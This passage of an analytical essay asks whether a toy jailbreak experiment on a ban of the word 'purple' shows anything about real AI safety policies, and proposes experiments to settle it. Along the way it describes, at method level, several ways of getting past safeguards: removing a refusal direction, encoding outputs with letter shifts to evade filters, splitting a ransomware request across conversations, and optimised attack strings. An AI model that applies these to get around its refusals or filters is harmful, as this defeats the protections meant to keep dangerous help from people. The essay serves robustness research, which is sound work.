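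Disguising a harmful answer can also make it less accurate. Two attacks that break up the request and obscure the reply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This gives rules against weapons some protection, because garbled instructions may be useless, but it doesn't protect a ban on the word "purple", because the attack succeeds if the word appears anywhere in the answer, even if the rest is ruined.

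The same model can be much harder to jailbreak for one harm than for another that is similarly familiar from pretraining, which suggests that familiarity isn't what makes rules hard to break. In tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, and found one in every system they tested. For one model, this took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for another category, though both are presumably familiar from pretraining. The institute points out that developers may build extra monitors for only one category, and that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block.

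It also found that a model's capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). General capability is only a rough measure of how clear a model's concept of harm is, but premise 4 would lead us to expect a stronger relation. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on the effort a company puts into its defences.

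Results from 2026 show the same unevenness. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Finding attacks that covered all the domains cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, so a skilled attacker might spend much less.

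Franco (2026) is more pessimistic about Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. After an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, he concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This may be compatible with FAR.AI's result. An attacker who can try many different attacks on each request has an easier task than one who needs a single attack that works across most of a domain, and Franco's categories probably include subjects that Anthropic defends less heavily.

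OpenAI's models show how quickly resistance to jailbreaks can change. UK government testers found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, but gives no figures.

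OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the two models may also differ in pretraining. But if OpenAI is right about the cause, a change in safety training removed most of the remaining failures on requests that both models could presumably identify as harmful.

### One mechanism behind many rules

A shared concept of harm lets a developer protect many cases at once, an advantage that a set of unrelated word bans lacks. In the low-resource study, a classifier tuned on examples from one of the six languages often worked for the others. With Gemma, its average F1 score was 0.912 in the tuning language and 0.908 in the rest. The transfer was less reliable with Llama, where the score dropped from 0.804 to 0.628.

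But if many rules depend on the same mechanism, an attacker who disables it disables them all. When Aziz and colleagues removed their direction, refusal of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Arditi and colleagues had found a similar result in English with a refusal direction. Neither edit targets a particular kind of harm, so an attacker who only wanted help with fraud would also remove the rule against weapons.

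This is a practical problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques remove refusal behaviour from such models using few resources, and that their developers can't fix the weakness afterwards. Its experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

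An arbitrary ban isn't safe from such an attacker either. Kim and colleagues trained their ban into a small set of added parameters, and anyone who had those parameters separately could leave them out. Whether the mechanism is shared therefore makes little difference for a single rule, but it matters when a developer has many. A hundred separate bans would take more work to train, but an attacker might also have to break them one by one.

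Someone who can only send messages to a hosted model can't edit its activity, so they would have to find a prompt that weakens the refusal signal. A universal jailbreak might work this way, but we can't infer that from its success across many questions, because the strings that broke the purple ban also worked on nearly every question even though they were aimed at a single rule.

Developers can limit the damage by adding safeguards that fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less about which attack attempts were dangerous than two classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. The probe shares a model with the refusal mechanism, so an attack that hid the harm from that model could defeat both, but a classifier running on a different model might still catch it. Developers can also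 update these outer layers after an attack. When Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic responded with a new classifier that it says blocks the exploit in over 99% of cases, CybersecAsia reports.

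## What does failure on a banned word show about real safety policies?

Kim and colleagues never asked their models for anything dangerous, so their result bears on harm policies only through an argument from the easier rule to the harder one:

1. Under attack, a method failed to enforce the ban on "purple".
2. Any method that can enforce a harm policy can also enforce the ban on "purple".
3. Therefore, the method can't enforce a harm policy.

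The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on step 2. Step 2 would be true if the colour ban were part of every harm policy, or if the ban were easier to enforce than a harm policy in every respect that matters.

### A smaller problem or a different one

Rando and colleagues defend toy problems by pointing to research on image classifiers, where researchers spent years studying attackers who may change each pixel only slightly. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to such attackers as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. It is necessary because an attacker who can change an image in any way can also change it slightly.

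A model could follow every harm rule and still say "purple", so the colour ban is not a sub-case of the weapon rule. The bomb-making study by Wang and colleagues does test a sub-case, since any sensible harm policy forbids help with bombs and a model that gives such help has broken the policy. Rando and colleagues mention another toy problem that would qualify, studying only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length. That restriction limits the attacker but keeps the rule the same, whereas the purple experiment replaces the rule.

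Direct preference optimisation works on any set of answer pairs, and its formula doesn't refer to harm. The purple result refutes the claim that this method can make a model keep *any* clearly defined rule under attack, since one broken rule is a counterexample. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the method works for harm.

Some real policies also resemble the colour ban. Wang and colleagues excluded attacks that merely force a model to produce a chosen string, but they grant that such attacks can matter. They give the example of a model that administers computers with full privileges and must never issue the command that deletes everything. The purple experiment is close to a direct test of a rule like that.

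### Where each rule has the advantage

For most harm policies, then, step 2 holds only if the colour ban is easier to enforce in every respect that matters. The table compares the ban with the weapon rule.

| Respect | Easier rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of definition | Colour | A text search settles every case |
| Available concept | Weapon | Pretraining presents weapons as dangerous and gives no reason to avoid "purple" |
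| Filtering outputs | Colour | A string check makes no mistakes, while a harm classifier does |
| Training data | Colour for quality, weapon for quantity | Labels for "purple" are perfect, but developers train far more on harm |
| Pull towards the forbidden output | Probably weapon | A model can refuse a weapon request at once, but has to avoid the word throughout an answer |
| Attacker's freedom to paraphrase | Colour | Only one string counts as a breach, while a recipe is dangerous in any wording |

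Banned words are easier to define partly for a mathematical reason. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers programs that read a model's output and either block it or let it through. If the model can produce any finite string, a program that never makes a mistake exists only when an algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a policy about what code would do when run does not.

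To see why, suppose a program could always determine whether a piece of code would ever erase a user's files. Take any code that erases nothing, and add a last line that erases the files. The new code erases them only if the original part finishes running, so the program could also determine whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all code.

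Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate, so a harm filter could still be right nearly all the time. The theorem is also about filters, and even a perfect filter for "purple" would not help a trained model resist an attack string.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about patterns in a text from rules about its meaning. Suppose an attacker asks a model to move every letter three places along the alphabet. "Purple" becomes "sxusoh", which doesn't break a ban on the word "purple", so the attacker has gained nothing. But a bomb recipe written in the same code can still be used by anyone who shifts the letters back. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a model can apply any such code and the user might know how to reverse it, no output filter can separate permitted meanings from forbidden ones. The filter has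 to allow everything or nothing. An attacker can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations, such as the individual functions of a ransomware program, and assemble them later.

That freedom is less useful to an automated search, which needs a fixed target string. "Purple" is an ideal target because producing the word is itself the breach. A narrow ban therefore leaves the attacker fewer ways to succeed, but the remaining one is easy to optimise for.

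The pull towards the forbidden output is hard to compare, because a request for a weapon also pulls a helpful model towards giving one. The difference lies in how long the model has to hold out. Suppose it avoids "purple" with a probability of 99.9% at each token, independently. Over an answer of 200 tokens it succeeds with probability

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

so it breaks the rule in nearly one answer in five. One stray word about chemistry doesn't produce a working bomb.

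Step 2 is therefore strictly false, since the colour ban isn't easier in every respect. Its two clearest advantages, being easier to define and easier to filter, also do little to help a trained model against an optimised string. They still help the researcher, because they rule out a poor definition as the cause of the failure.

### Coverage or a missing concept?

If the definition wasn't at fault, one explanation is that the search finds prompts far from anything in the training data, where the model no longer follows the ban. Kim and colleagues favour this explanation and use an existing term for it, "mismatched generalization". The pretrained-concept objection suggests instead that the model had no concept of "purple" as something forbidden, so it had nothing to generalise from.

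After DPO training, all three models scored 100% on ordinary questions they had never seen, and the ban even generalised to French. A model with nothing to generalise from should have made mistakes on those questions, so the results support the coverage explanation.

The adversarial training results also count against the missing-concept explanation. The retrained models withstood new strings from the search on the earlier models, but failed against strings from a new search. The banned word and whatever the models had learned about it in pretraining stayed the same, while the attacks' resemblance to the training data changed. The explanation also has trouble accounting for Llama-2-chat. After adversarial training, no attack that kept the chat template broke its ban on "purple", yet nothing suggests that its pretraining gave it more reason to avoid the word than the other models had.

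Harm rules also fail against optimised strings. In the bomb-making study, one such string worked every time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the model's training data presumably included plenty about the dangers of bombs.

The best reply is that coverage depends on what the model learned from the training examples as well as on the examples themselves, and learning a concept might extend it to more cases. Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests that it represents as harmful. If it still represents a bomb request as harmful when someone adds a string of gibberish, it might still refuse, even though no training example contained gibberish. A model that had only learned to avoid a word in ordinary questions would have no such protection. The perfect scores can't rule out such narrow learning, because the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions.

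The two explanations can both be true, and saying "the prompts lay outside coverage" partly restates the failure. But the reply holds only if the concept helps against prompts found by search, and the little evidence on that is discouraging. Li and colleagues found a gap in attack success that chance could easily explain, and Sam and colleagues found that the models with the clearest internal separation of safe from unsafe text were not the hardest to attack. A search can also leave the concept intact and break only its link to refusal.

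Researchers could test whether a model's internal concept of harm helps protect a harm rule from adversarial strings. They would take a model that follows the rule on ordinary prompts, attach a string known to break the rule to a harmful request, and measure the model's internal harmfulness signal. If the signal stayed high while the model complied, the model still represented the request as harmful, but this didn't protect the rule. If the signal collapsed, the search for the string had to suppress the concept as well, and a rule with no concept behind it might have been broken after less searching.

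### How far the objection moves the odds

Even if the colour ban lacks an advantage that harm rules have, its failure can still be evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much. Let "can" mean that a method is able to enforce a harm policy under attack, and "fail" that it failed on the toy rule:

$$P(\text{can} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{can})\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{can})}{P(\text{can})\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{can}) + P(\text{cannot})\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{cannot})}$$

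The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and no experiment supplies them. Imagine 1,000 proposed methods, of which 300 can enforce a harm policy and 700 can't. Of the 700, 95% fail on the toy rule, which is 665 methods. If step 2 is nearly right, only 5% of the capable methods fail on it, which is 15. A method that has failed is then a capable one with probability

$$\frac{15}{15 + 665} \approx 0.02$$

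Now grant the objection, and suppose that 30% of the capable methods fail on the toy rule because it gives them no pretrained concept to work with. That is 90 methods, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{90}{90 + 665} \approx 0.12$$

If the objection is right, a method that fails the toy test is about five times as likely to be capable as it would otherwise be. But the failure still lowers that probability from 30% to less than 15%. For it to stay as high as 20%, about 55% of capable methods would have to fail on "purple".

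The 95% may also be too high. If the toy rule is easier, many methods that can't enforce a harm policy should pass it. If only half of them fail, the probability after a failure is about 4% without the objection and 20% with it.

Applying the rule again for each model or each new banned word would also overcount the evidence. Three small models trained the same way on the same questions would probably fail for the same reason, so they count for much less than three independent tests.

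### What carries over

The objection about pretrained concepts doesn't change the need to test defences against attacks adapted to them. The perplexity filter stopped every existing attack string, but it stopped few of the attacks adapted to it. A researcher who had run only the existing strings would have reported a perfect defence, whichever output the rule banned. The workshop version of the paper recommends the purple rule partly to prevent that false sense of security.

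Some claims about a method's general weakness carry over to real safety policies better than others. Kim and colleagues argue that attackers can always exploit the gap between a rule of thumb about prompts and the true definition of a forbidden output. This argument applies directly to a filter that ignores what the prompt asks for. It is weaker for training, because training can draw on whatever the model already represents. The purple result gives some reason to suspect that preference training on ordinary questions will also fail to enforce a harm rule against optimised strings, but it does not establish it.

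The failure rates and search times from the purple experiment hardly carry over to real safety policies, because they describe one word, one kind of training and one search. Even for the same word, the number of search steps varied a lot with the training method. Against models trained with PPO, the search found a 50-token string in 200 steps on all three models, far fewer than it needed after DPO. (The PPO figures are for the single best string and the DPO step counts are averages, so the true difference is probably smaller.) If the training method alone can change the effort this much, the effort needed to break a colour rule shouldn't be used to estimate the effort needed to break a weapon rule. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a policy about meaning as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. By that standard, an error rate measured on "purple"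 can't be used to estimate the rate for weapons.

Success on the toy rule wouldn't show that a model can enforce a real safety policy either. A string check enforces the colour ban perfectly but is useless against a harmful recipe that avoids the banned words. When Candussio and colleagues blocked tokens in their Taboo experiment, the model had to use synonyms and roundabout descriptions, which is the aim of the game but would defeat a harm policy.

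With the original invented figures, 285 of the 300 capable methods pass the toy rule and only 35 of the others do, so a method that passes has an 89% chance of being capable. If half of the incapable methods passed, that chance would drop to 45%. What can be concluded from success therefore depends heavily on how many incapable methods can pass, and a rule that software can check by matching letters encourages methods that only match letters.

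Published views on toy tests are closer than they may seem. Rando and colleagues give two legitimate reasons to study attacks, exposing real security problems and advancing scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state which one applies. Formal toy problems serve the second. They also report the opposing view that researchers have moved away from toy problems because they are finally working on real security. The bomb-making study falls between a toy problem and a real security test, since it covers a narrow problem but uses a real harm rule. The purple experiment is useful for the scientific study of enforcement, but it is a poor security test of any particular harm policy.

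### An experiment that could decide it

To test whether a pretrained concept makes a rule harder to break, researchers would have to vary the concept separately from the type of rule. Four bans would be enough for a first test.

| | Pretraining treats it as bad | Pretraining treats it as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a word | A racial slur | "Purple" |
| Ban on a meaning | Help with weapons | Advice on gardening |

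The researchers would begin with a base model whose training data predate chatbots, then train one copy on each ban, using the same method and number of answer pairs. Repeating this with, say, 30, 300 and 3,000 pairs would also show whether familiar prohibitions need less data. Before this training, the model should break each ban equally often on the test questions. The model should also either be allowed to refuse under all four bans or have to answer without the forbidden part under all four.

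Each ban would then face the same attack budget, with a cap on computing time and human hours. For each breach, the researchers should record the number of search steps. Let $S$ be the base-2 logarithm of that number. The average effect of a familiar prohibition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{\text{slur}} - S_{\text{purple}}) + (S_{\text{weapons}} - S_{\text{gardening}})\right]$$

A value of 1 would mean that familiar bans typically take twice as many steps to break. If the objection is right, the value should be clearly positive. If coverage explains nearly everything, it should be close to zero. A third possibility is that both bans on meaning take more steps to break than both bans on words, which would suggest that models follow rules more reliably when the rules match how they organise information, whether or not anyone disapproves of the content.

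Grading needs the same care. Wang and colleagues used human judges. They considered a hidden automated grader that the defender could query only a limited number of times, but saw no settled way to limit or track those queries. In this experiment, people should grade answers under all four bans without knowing how the model was trained, and the researchers should decide beforehand whether "PUrPLE" counts as the banned word. The graders should read a random sample of answers. Wang and colleagues saved labour by mainly reading answers with a moderate number of alarming words such as "shrapnel", which is a good way to find a failure but would distort a comparison of failure rates.

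Slurs and colour words differ in much more than disapproval, including how often they appear and which words appear near them. A cleaner experiment would create the disapproval. One group of small models would be pretrained on invented text in which decent people avoid the word "purple" and regard gardening as dangerous, and another on text with equally many neutral mentions of both. The bans, questions and attacks would be identical, so any consistent difference would have to come from pretraining. Li and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters from scratch for a similar purpose, so this is expensive but feasible. It would also avoid producing any weapon instructions.

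The sample has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Li and colleagues found (46% against 38.5%) at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about

$$\left(\frac{2.8}{0.075}\right)^2 (0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.385 \times 0.615) \approx 680$$

requests per model, compared with their 200. That assumes independent results, and a single string that works on nearly every question would violate the assumption badly. The researchers would therefore gain more from repeating the training and the search many times, with several words and topics in each cell, than from adding questions.
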